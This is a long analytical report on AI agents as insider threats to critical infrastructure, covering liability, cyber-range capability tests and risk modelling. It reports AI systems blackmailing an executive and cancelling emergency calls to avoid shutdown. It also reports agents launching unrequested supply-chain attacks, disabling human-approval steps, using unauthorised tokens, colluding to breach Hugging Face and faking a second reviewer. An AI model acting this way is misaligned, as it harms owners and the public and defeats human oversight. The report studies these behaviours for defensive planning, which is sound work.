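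In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones, but in both later papers they say only that this might be so. The reasons they give are an AI's speed, its strangeness to human observers and the likelihood that it has learned from every published insider case. Defenders also have some advantages. A company can record every command an agent sends, and it can test the same model in thousands of trial situations before giving it a login. Martin and Mercer think a thorough evaluation of a language model might take a day, whereas reliably judging a person's character takes far longer.

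The table's human column rests on much more evidence than its AI column. It draws on decades of security practice and known cases. For the AI column, Martin and Mercer had four illustrations, including a robot in China that persuaded other robots to leave their stations and a language model that traded on an inside tip and then hid its reasons. They think such cases can be explained without a human-like intention to deceive. The AI entries are best read as hypotheses about where to look.

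### Apollo Research's argument

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) treats misaligned AI as an actual insider risk, not just as analogous to one. The memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. It covers American government agencies and their contractors, but its argument would apply equally to a power station.

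They start from the definition of insider risk that the US National Insider Threat Task Force adopted in 2012. On their reading, an insider has authorised access to something valuable and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not.

Their first premise is that AI systems now receive such access. The US Department of War has put AI models on classified networks. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on the platform may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The premise is well supported for defence, but the evidence is thinner for infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that AI agents increasingly operate in infrastructure but doesn't give a count. The threat also depends on what the agents do, since one that drafts letters for a water company poses a much smaller threat than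 one that runs its pumps.

The second premise is that AI systems can take harmful actions that nobody in the organisation intended. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In other tests, models secretly gained extra permissions, lied about what they had done or tried to disable the systems that supervised them. These behaviours could make any harm larger and delay its discovery. The premise also covers plain mistakes, such as accidentally disclosing secrets.

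Apollo Research concludes from these premises that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. It recommends that the US government test models under realistic pressure, monitor them continuously after deployment, and add controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both. Apollo Research itself tests models for this kind of behaviour, so it has a stake in the advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

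The premises support a weaker conclusion, that if AI systems have authorised access and can misuse it, they pose an insider risk on the 2012 definition. To show that this risk is indistinguishable from the human kind, Pistillo and colleagues would also have to show that the differences between people and AI systems don't matter to the defender. They make a good case that the harm could look the same, since stopping a pump has the same effect whether a person or an AI system does it. Most of the objections concern a separate question, whether the causes, warning signs and remedies are the same.

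### Four objections

Martin and Mercer regard limited physical reach as a major difference between AI systems and people, at least for now. Rodney Wilkinson could work inside Koeberg's most sensitive areas, but an AI agent can't physically enter a site. This limits the harm an agent can do in an office much more than at a pumping station because, as Martin and Mercer point out, an AI can have physical effects through infrastructure control systems. An agent with access to the pump controller could cut off the town's water, while one confined to the billing system would have little ability to do so. The Australian guidance recommends AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an owner who followed that advice would largely limit the physical reach of agents at its own site.

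AI agents can extend their reach by hiring people, though perhaps by less than headlines suggest. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. Two weeks after its launch in February 2026, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. Registering is easy, and the figure does not show how many workers have completed a job. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that some users call the site a scam, and quotes a listing for someone to bring a man in Barcelona a cold Pepsi. A stranger hired through such a site would also have no badge, so the greater concern for a guarded facility is an agent that can send instructions to employees and approved contractors, who can already get in.

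Another objection is that behaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to real work, as Pistillo and colleagues concede. Researchers often build their tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that misbehaves in them may never do so at a water company. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the tests show what models can do, and that odd behaviour has occasionally appeared outside tests. Krook gives the example of an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training, though its task did not require it.

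The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour while someone is evaluating them, so a good test result may be no better a guide to behaviour in real use than a bad one. A test showing that an agent is capable of sabotage is enough to justify limits on what it can reach, but not to estimate how often it would cause harm. For human insiders, a programme can at least draw on a record of real saboteurs.

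Some critics would reject the comparison on the grounds that AI systems have no intentions. Martin and Mercer hold that language models lack consciousness in the human sense and so do not scheme as a person would. They attribute a model's "intent" to its design and instructions, but accept that unwanted behaviour can emerge that is in neither. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* similarly cautions in its comparison that the risks that depend on scheming may never materialise if an AI agent has no motivation.

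This objection largely doesn't apply to Pistillo and colleagues' definition of insider risk, which covers unwitting harm. It matters more for *sabotage*, which has to be deliberate. A workable test is how the system responds when someone gets in its way. If an agent disrupts a service as a step towards some goal, and finds another way to disrupt it after an engineer reverses the change, a defender should plan for it as for a saboteur, regardless of its internal states. By that test, the agent that kept turning off the pumps to save electricity could be a saboteur, but the one that drained the wrong tank could not. The test is for planning defences and should not be used to assign blame.

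The strongest objection to the word "indistinguishable" is that copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses. Ten contractors have different histories, so a grievance that turns one of them into a saboteur probably won't affect the other nine. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which foreign agents corrupt a single AI system that writes code, and so weaken software at banks, defence contractors and government agencies at once. When the developer discovers the problem nine months later, nobody can tell which of the code written in that time is safe.

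Shared weaknesses also undermine the common safeguard of having a second reviewer check each change. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous change in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred. If they are two copies of one model with the same blind spot, both will miss close to one in ten. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which should help as long as the vendors did not train them on the same faulty data.

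The similarity between copies of a model also helps the owner. An owner that catches one copy committing sabotage knows to suspect the others, whereas catching one employee planting a logic bomb reveals little about the rest of the staff. The owner can then withdraw all the copies that afternoon, provided that people can still run the pumps without them.

AI systems with access to critical equipment therefore belong in an insider programme, as Pistillo and colleagues argue. But a programme that treated them simply as extra staff would be badly designed, because it would look for grievances they may not have and assume that a second reviewer judges independently of the first.

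### Rules written for "a person"

American insider rules mostly ignore AI systems because their drafters had people in mind. In October 2011 an executive order required federal agencies with access to classified information to set up insider threat programmes, and a national policy and minimum standards followed in November 2012, according to ODNI's *National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) Mission*. The web version of Apollo Research's memorandum *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites the wording of three later texts: section 951 of the defence authorisation act for 2017 and Defense Department Instruction 5205.16 refer to "a person", and the manual for contractors that handle classified information defines insiders as "personnel".

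As a result, an agency may have a file on every clerk who can open a classified folder but none on an AI agent that opens thousands of them. Nobody is responsible for asking whether the agent is still trustworthy, what behaviour should lead to it losing access, or who should remove that access. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to write rules for this. They suggest that, without such rules, AI might now be a greater insider risk than people. That is possible, but the lack of rules doesn't establish it, because the size of the risk also depends on how often AI systems misuse their access.

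The gap is narrower in one respect than the memorandum implies, because agencies can already use their ordinary cyber security rules to limit what an AI agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to handle AI security within those rules rather than as a separate discipline, but it warns in the same guidance that controls designed for people do not always work on AI agents. Changing "person" to "entity" in the texts would accomplish little by itself, because an agency can't check an AI's criminal record or interview its former employers. Martin and Mercer's nearest substitutes are to evaluate the model before deployment, examine its training data, and check its reputation with other users.

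The 2011 order and the contractor manual also don't usually cover a town's water company, because the order applies to federal agencies with access to classified information and the manual applies to firms that handle it. Better wording would make no difference to the company unless its own regulator required an insider programme. CISA's voluntary *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reaches more of these companies. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the guide's new revision, the first since 2020, deals with machine identities, the logins that belong to software.

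### Who answers for the harm

Tim Lloyd and Davis Lu went to prison for sabotage, but an AI system can't be imprisoned, and under current law it isn't a person that a court could convict. Krook, whose paper deals mostly with English criminal law, considers five scenarios in which an AI agent commits or organises a crime, and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer or a person the agent hires would be guilty.

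Criminal liability is easiest to establish when the AI's operator is malicious. The clerk who told the agent to stop the pumps both acted and meant harm, and the record of his requests could be evidence against him. Of the 20 outcomes that Krook examines, this is the only one in which somebody is clearly liable. The developer might also face a charge of criminal negligence if it foresaw such misuse and built no safeguards, but common-law courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act.

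When an AI has been compromised, there is also a guilty person, the attacker, though the police may not find them. Krook has no scenario for this exact case. His closest involves a user who hides their identity, and there he expects nobody to be held responsible for the crime except perhaps a hired helper who knew what was going on. The water company's staff would have committed no crime by running a product they believed to be sound.

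Misaligned AI produces what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is responsible. The AI's operator did not intend the crime, the developer did not foresee it, and the AI is not a legal person. But the developer may not be able to use that excuse for long. Pistillo and colleagues cite AI companies' own reports of models that sabotaged tasks or tried to blackmail people, and a company that has published such results will find it harder to claim that it could not have imagined such behavior. A court might still ask whether the company foresaw this particular kind of crime, which is a stricter test.

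Criminal law does little about honest mistakes either, whether a person or a machine makes them. When an AI agent drains the wrong tank, it is more useful to ask who at the company allowed it to drain a tank without a second check, and what the supplier promised. Civil claims, contracts and regulators can deal with those questions without proof of a guilty mind.

An unwitting helper is usually not guilty of the crime. English law treats someone who commits the physical act without knowing that it is criminal as an *innocent agent*, and places the guilt on whoever directed them. Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. Only the husband was guilty of murder. The plumber who closed the hospital's valve is in the wife's position, unless he suspected something and chose not to ask. But if a misaligned AI agent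 sent him, no person is in the husband's position to be found guilty.

Krook finds no liable party in 9 of the 20 outcomes and conditional liability in 10, and concludes that the law needs reform. Five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, once in each scenario, so the count somewhat overstates the gap. He rejects criminal responsibility for AI systems as impractical, partly because a user could start a fresh copy of an agent that a court had punished. He would instead impose strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, on users and hired helpers for risks that are common knowledge, and on developers for public harm.

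Strict liability seems harsh for the plumber, who had a valid work order and knew less about the plan than anyone else. Krook himself warns that the police may be tempted to pursue the hired person when no one else can be identified. His tables also have no separate row for a company that deploys an agent and leaves it running. At the pumping station, that company is the infrastructure owner, which decided to let the agent control the pumps and issue work orders.

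## Evidence on whether AI systems can and would commit sabotage

An infrastructure owner deciding whether to let an AI agent run a pumping station needs to know whether the agent could sabotage it and whether it would. Researchers measure ability by telling a model to attack a practice network and recording how far it gets. They measure inclination by giving it a different task and watching whether it does harm anyway. A model can score high on ability and low on inclination, or the reverse.

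### Attacks on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built two practice networks, called *cyber ranges*. One imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, and the attack on it has seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

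In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to take over the office network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers that the range also contains, so the failure revealed little about how it would handle industrial controllers. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had taken over the office network in 6 of 10 attempts and had become the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

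Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, but they show that the model can carry out the attack. The change between versions should also worry owners, because the model's name stayed the same. An owner who tests an AI agent and then accepts an update from the supplier is running a version it has not tested.

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than real sites. They have no active defenders and lack common defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also starts inside the network, which spares an outside hacker a hard part of the job. This hardly matters for insider sabotage, because an AI agent with its own login already has access. The lack of active defenders is a bigger limitation, and AISI says it cannot tell from these results how the models would perform against a well-defended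 system.

Using more computing power also helps the attacker. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used on an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no point at which these gains stopped.

Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that sells cyber security services, tested models against real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia has a stand-in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. The models met all eight of the company's objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). For the last objective, they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the control equipment in just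 over 16 minutes. Under the rules, the models had to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened.

This network's firewalls and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and on one run a local setting blocked a command to start a motor remotely. The models often found another route, but they relied heavily on default passwords, which a careful owner would have changed. Their perfect score is therefore partly due to how the factory was set up.

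### The Frenos study of attack plans

Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems, ran 16,980 tests of whether ten AI models could plan an attack on facilities such as water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks these down into 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 runs in a simulator. The three best models produced a workable plan in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts.

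The other seven models did much worse. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of them, which Frenos also considered frontier models, scored between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent. The other four were *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The best foreign one scored 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent. These rates alone don't show whether a model that failed was unable to plan the attack or refused to.

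Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos gave the models information about the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the objective. The models had to put the actions in a working order, and a simulator determined whether the plan would have succeeded. Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed permissions that the attacker did not have. The study therefore doesn't show that a model could find a real water plant, get into it and carry out the plan.

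The headline figure may also be unreliable, because Frenos benefits when utilities worry about attacks and has not named the models, so nobody else can repeat the tests on them. But its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and that better tools might have raised the scores.

The supplied information makes the study a fairly good simulation of an insider attack, though a poor one of an outside attack. A disgruntled maintenance engineer already knows the site's layout, has some access, and can describe both to a chatbot. He may well lack only the order of the steps, which the best models provided nine times out of ten.

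### Newer and freely available models

AISI's range results date from the spring, and models have since become better at hacking in general. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Neither result is specific to industrial equipment.

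OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse before the release, but these do less for models that people can download and modify. AISI's tests found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In 2025 AISI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months. It cautions that they may not match the latest gains as quickly.

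### A Mexican water utility and other real attacks

Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help plan and conduct the campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. They then tried and failed to get from there into the utility's operational technology.

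Claude did more than write code on request. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified, without being told, a system close to the plant's controls as a possible critical target and looked for a way through. This was clearly misuse, since people chose the victim and wanted the break-in. It is less clear how much the AI contributed. Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated, advertises its report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, as covering the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment, but it found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control systems. The models invented no new attack technique, though they reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed.

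In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and others warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated code to prepare attacks on Siemens industrial controllers in the United States (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies described scouting and tool development.

Attacks that did physical harm are harder to connect to AI. Over six months in 2026, hackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing floods and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security noted in October that nobody had publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI, although Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) discusses some of them under a headline that suggests AI played a large part.

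AI may also have played a role in a wave of attacks on refrigeration in European supermarkets that autumn. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reported in December that an Iranian government-backed group was building AI models into its operations. The security firm Recorded Future thinks this group or an affiliate probably carried out the attacks, but it has not established whether they involved AI.

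### The 2025 blackmail experiments

All the attackers so far were people with their own motives. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes the best-known experiments on whether a model would turn against its owner without being told to. The experiments are more than a year old, and the models tested are several generations behind current ones.

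The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the model had a harmless business goal, then read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told it to act on either fact. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

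The experiment closest to sabotage was more extreme than the blackmail one. The executive was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Disabling an alarm to avoid being replaced is what a water company would fear from an agent with access to safety equipment.

But the scenarios were highly artificial. The researchers left the models few other ways to reach their goals and gave them the compromising facts directly. They said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models may also have suspected a test, although it is hard to say whether this would make blackmail more or less likely. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it believed the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was being tested.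 This makes it difficult to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting, but what a model writes about its beliefs is imperfect evidence of what drives its actions.

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored perfectly on this test, with no blackmail. That is real progress on the behaviour Anthropic was trying to remove. It is weaker evidence about sabotage in general, because the test had been public for months and a developer can correct the faults it knows about without correcting others.

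### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's *classifiers*, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In a fully simulated setting, Astra carried out a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other people would install. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* identifies the targets as simulated volunteers who maintain open-source software.

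*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. Completing an attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed. Astra, the newer model, is a much better hacker, so the difference could reflect its skill rather than a greater inclination to attack. Sol might also have tried in 29.2 per cent of runs and failed in nearly four out of five of those attempts. The figures do show that Astra tried in at least 29.2 per cent of runs.

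An ordinary customer would see a lower rate, because the classifiers would block some of the attempts. Turning the classifiers off is still the right way to study what a model is inclined to do, since blocking an attempt does not remove the model's tendency to make it.

Astra seems to behave better in office work. Socket, which sells software security, also describes a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra altered a script to get round a safeguard on a live system. In another, it turned off the requirement for a person to approve each action, then scheduled an automatic job. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

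Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. If that rate carried over to a water company, an agent that performed 100 tasks a day would produce about one flag every 16 days. Most such lapses would probably harm nobody, but owners rely on agents not to switch off approval steps.

The two results for Astra are compatible because the tasks differ. A hacking exercise gives the model permission to break into something and tests whether it respects the limits, whereas a model sorting office files has no such permission. Owners should therefore be especially wary of agents that they use for security testing on live networks, where an agent told to attack one machine may also attack a neighbouring one.

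### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

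No outsider had subverted the agents and nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in, which leaves misalignment or a mistake. Misalignment is the better description, because the organised use of an unauthorised message board makes an innocent mix-up about the target unlikely. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. That motive is more open to dispute, because the evidence for it comes largely from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning can be incomplete.

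The agents in the breach were seeking information, not trying to cause damage, so it was not sabotage in the sense used here. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argued in POWER that infrastructure companies should treat it and similar incidents at Anthropic as near-misses, in which a serious attack was a side effect of pursuing another goal. He has a commercial interest in selling security products, but the comparison is sensible because an attack can shut down pumps even if that wasn't its goal.

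### Anthropic's and AISI's own incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. The company had misconfigured the evaluations. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

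Humans made the first error by letting the models reach real organisations during the evaluations. The models were mistaken if they believed their targets were part of the exercise, and misaligned if they did not. Better labels and barriers around a test would prevent that mistake, but would only contain misalignment.

AISI had a similar incident. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems, according to CyberScoop. They had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled.

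In one of these cases, an agent proposed a tampered change to someone else's software, then had a second agent pretend to be a reviewer who had checked it. A human saboteur would need an accomplice to do this. Requiring a second person to approve each change depends on that person being real, and AI agents can easily invent one.

The programmer Simon Willison thought the incident "entirely unsurprising". He correctly pointed out that the agents had escaped from nothing, because AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off the classifiers. The testers could easily have prevented the attacks, but the agents still targeted people whom nobody had told them to attack. The incident is probably best described as misalignment made possible by a careless set-up. The overall rate of 10 runs in 122, or 8 per cent, is a poor guide to any one model, because it pools several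 that behaved differently.

Less evidence is available about the US government websites that OpenAI's agents probed over the summer. OpenAI disclosed the probing in September and paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The agents may have mistaken which sites were in bounds, or they may have been misaligned, if they worked around a restriction to reach the sites. Outsiders would need to see the agents' instructions and the barriers they met to determine which explanation is right.

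### The deleted database at PocketOS

A serious accident occurred in ordinary commercial use in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small American company that makes car-rental software. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had run into a login problem while working on a test copy of the system. It then used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete some storage, guessing that this would affect only the test copy.

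The deletion was a mistake, since the agent was wrong about what it was deleting and had nothing to gain from the loss. Its use of a token that nobody had given it for the job was somewhat more worrying. Crane blamed the hosting company as well as the agent, because the token gave far more access than its purpose required and the backups were stored alongside the original data. An employee with the same token could have done the same damage, but most would have taken longer than nine seconds because they would have hesitated first.

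### From a stolen login to a wrecked machine

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI system planting a hidden destructive device in critical infrastructure, whether by its own choice or on someone's orders. The closest case is the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which put hidden code in other people's systems. But it came out of a break-in during a test, and the victims were not power stations or waterworks.

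The absence of a known case is only moderately reassuring. AI agents have had access to important systems for only a short time, and owners may mistake sabotage for a breakdown, as the council at Maroochy first did.

A better reason to think such cases are rare is that breaking into a control system takes different skills from wrecking the equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that whether an attack reaches machinery depends on whether the attacker understands it well enough to break it. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". At one food plant, the attackers changed the password on the main controller and locked the staff out, a nuisance that required little understanding of how food is made.

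That understanding is partly general and partly local. An engineer can learn from a manual how a type of pump works, but not how a particular station's pumps are connected, what load they carry or which of them the town can do without. AI is making the general part faster and cheaper to acquire. Sean Tufts of Claroty, another security company, told Sabin that his firm had used AI to reproduce six months of manual research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about six dollars. Local knowledge is harder for an outsider to get, even with AI.

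A saboteur also has to contend with protections that work independently of the controller. Many machines have cut-outs that stop them when they get too hot or run too fast, regardless of the software. Staff may notice that something is wrong and switch to manual control. A device meant to act months later must also survive every inspection, repair and software update in between, and if it is a physical object, someone has to carry it in.

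The published tests barely address these obstacles. AISI measured progress through a simulated network, and Frenos had a simulator judge the plans. Booz Allen's robotic arm moved but still worked afterwards. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a test closer to a real process. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They worked much faster than people could have alone. They aimed to find weaknesses for the defenders to repair, and the simulated plant had no staff who might notice cloudy water.

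An AI agent that works at the station begins with several of these advantages. The owner may well have given it the drawings, maintenance records and years of alarm history, because it needs them to do its job. It would still have to defeat the independent cut-outs to destroy a pump. But sabotage includes interrupting service, and an agent that can switch the pumps off can do that without special knowledge of how they break. Sabin notes that industrial systems can fail when they receive unexpected traffic or commands, so even a clumsy attempt might be enough.

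## How the risk is modelled and estimated

A water company can write a complete threat model for its pumping station and still not know how much to spend on protecting it. Nuclear regulators address this by specifying an adversary that a site must be able to defeat. Other industries more often multiply the probability of an attack by the loss it would cause. Both methods require evidence, but there is little about human insiders and even less about AI systems.

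### The adversary a nuclear site must defeat

The *design basis threat*, the nuclear industry's version of a threat model, covers insiders and outsiders who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. The IAEA expects state authorities to define the threat from credible information, including the motives and abilities of possible insiders. The site's owner then adds local details, such as the crime rate and whether organised hostile groups operate nearby.

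A design basis threat need not state how probable an attack is. Nobody can predict whether a saboteur will attack a particular plant next year, but engineers can test whether the plant would stop one. However, a site that is well protected against the adversary in the document may still be vulnerable to others. A description that covered only guerrillas cutting through the fence would have left out Rodney Wilkinson, who worked at Koeberg, and an AI agent with a login would fall outside any description that covers only people.

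The IAEA's method for assessing insider threats begins with the access (including remote access through computer networks), authority and knowledge that each job provides. It then sorts malicious insiders by what they would be willing to do.

| Type of insider | Conduct | What it takes to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Only supplies information to another adversary | Will probably withdraw if identification looks likely |
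| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit, for example by ignoring an alarm | Identification; may risk detection, but probably not being identified |
| Active, violent | Will also use force against staff | A response force, as with an outsider |

This scheme relies on most insiders being afraid of getting caught, and an AI agent may not be. Its login identifies it from the first command, and nobody knows whether the risk of getting caught would make it stop. An owner should count the agent as stopped only when it has lost its access.

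### Testing a site against scenarios

The owner then pairs each target with a type of insider and writes a scenario. It lists the actions the insider would have to take, where each would happen and which protective measures the insider would meet there. Staff estimate whether those measures would detect the attempt, and whether anyone could respond before the damage was done. They compare the result with criteria that the regulator has usually set in advance. If the site fails, the owner improves its protection and repeats the evaluation.

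Exercises can supply some of the numbers. At the pumping station, a manager could authorise a harmless change to the controller's software, tell nobody on the inspection team, and see whether the monthly check finds it. If the check finds it in three trials out of ten, the company can estimate the detection rate at roughly 30 per cent. This is better than a guess, although ten trials leave a wide margin of error.

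Insiders make scenarios harder to write. An outsider's attack follows a path from the fence to the target, and planners can time each stage. An insider may take steps in an unexpected order, months apart, or commit one small act and wait to see whether anyone notices. The IAEA therefore warns that a path or timeline may not suit the analysis of insiders. Collusion adds to the number of scenarios, because a site with 200 insiders has 19,900 possible pairs of conspirators. The IAEA suggests evaluating the measures that hinder any conspiracy, such as surveillance and dividing up sensitive knowledge, instead of writing thousands of scenarios.

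The IAEA concedes that the effectiveness of preventive measures is hard to quantify. An exercise can show how often guards spot a forged pass, but not how many saboteurs a background check has turned away. A site that spends only on what it can measure will probably neglect vetting and good management.

### Attempts, success and loss

A site that passes its scenarios may still have more protection than it needs, or less than it could cheaply have. To compare costs with benefits, an owner needs an estimate of risk. The simplest formula is:

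*risk = chance of an attempt in a year × chance that the attempt succeeds × loss if it succeeds*

Suppose the chance that someone tries to sabotage a power station is 0.001 a year, the chance of success is 0.2 and the loss would be $500 million. The risk is 0.001 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $100,000 a year. (All these figures are invented.)

A power station with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of losing $500 million to sabotage, and no other sabotage losses, loses an average of $100,000 a year. Petty theft that costs $100,000 every year has the same average, but the owner can pay for it out of the maintenance budget. A loss of $500 million might bankrupt the owner and leave a city without power. The owner therefore also needs to know the chance of such a loss, which is about 0.6 per cent over 30 years.

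The average is even less informative when many sites are at risk, because it does not show whether they would fail together. Across 1,000 such stations, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the attacks are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance each year that at least one succeeds, and the country will probably have to deal with one ruined station at a time. If all 1,000 stations instead use copies of one AI agent with the same hidden fault, so that either all of them fail or none does, the expected loss is still $100 million a year. But it now comes from a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of losing every station at once, at a cost of $500 billion, with no neighbouring station left to supply power.

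The answer is also only as reliable as its least reliable input. Suppose a new safeguard costs $60,000 a year and halves the chance of success. On the figures above, it saves $50,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying. If the chance of an attempt is really 0.01, it saves $500,000 a year and is well worth buying. The evidence for the three inputs varies in quality, and it differs between people and AI systems.

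| Input | A malicious employee | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | Past cases, which rarely come with a count of the employees who did no harm | Tests of inclination and records of near-misses, which may not carry over to ordinary work |
| Chance of success | Exercises at the site | Trial attacks on a copy of the site's systems |
| Loss | Cost of repairs and of the days without service | The same |

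An owner also has to find out whether AI agents can reach the equipment. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Thirty-seven per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control in their operational technology. Of the deployments already in operation, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. For another 26 per cent, respondents did not know whether the AI could.

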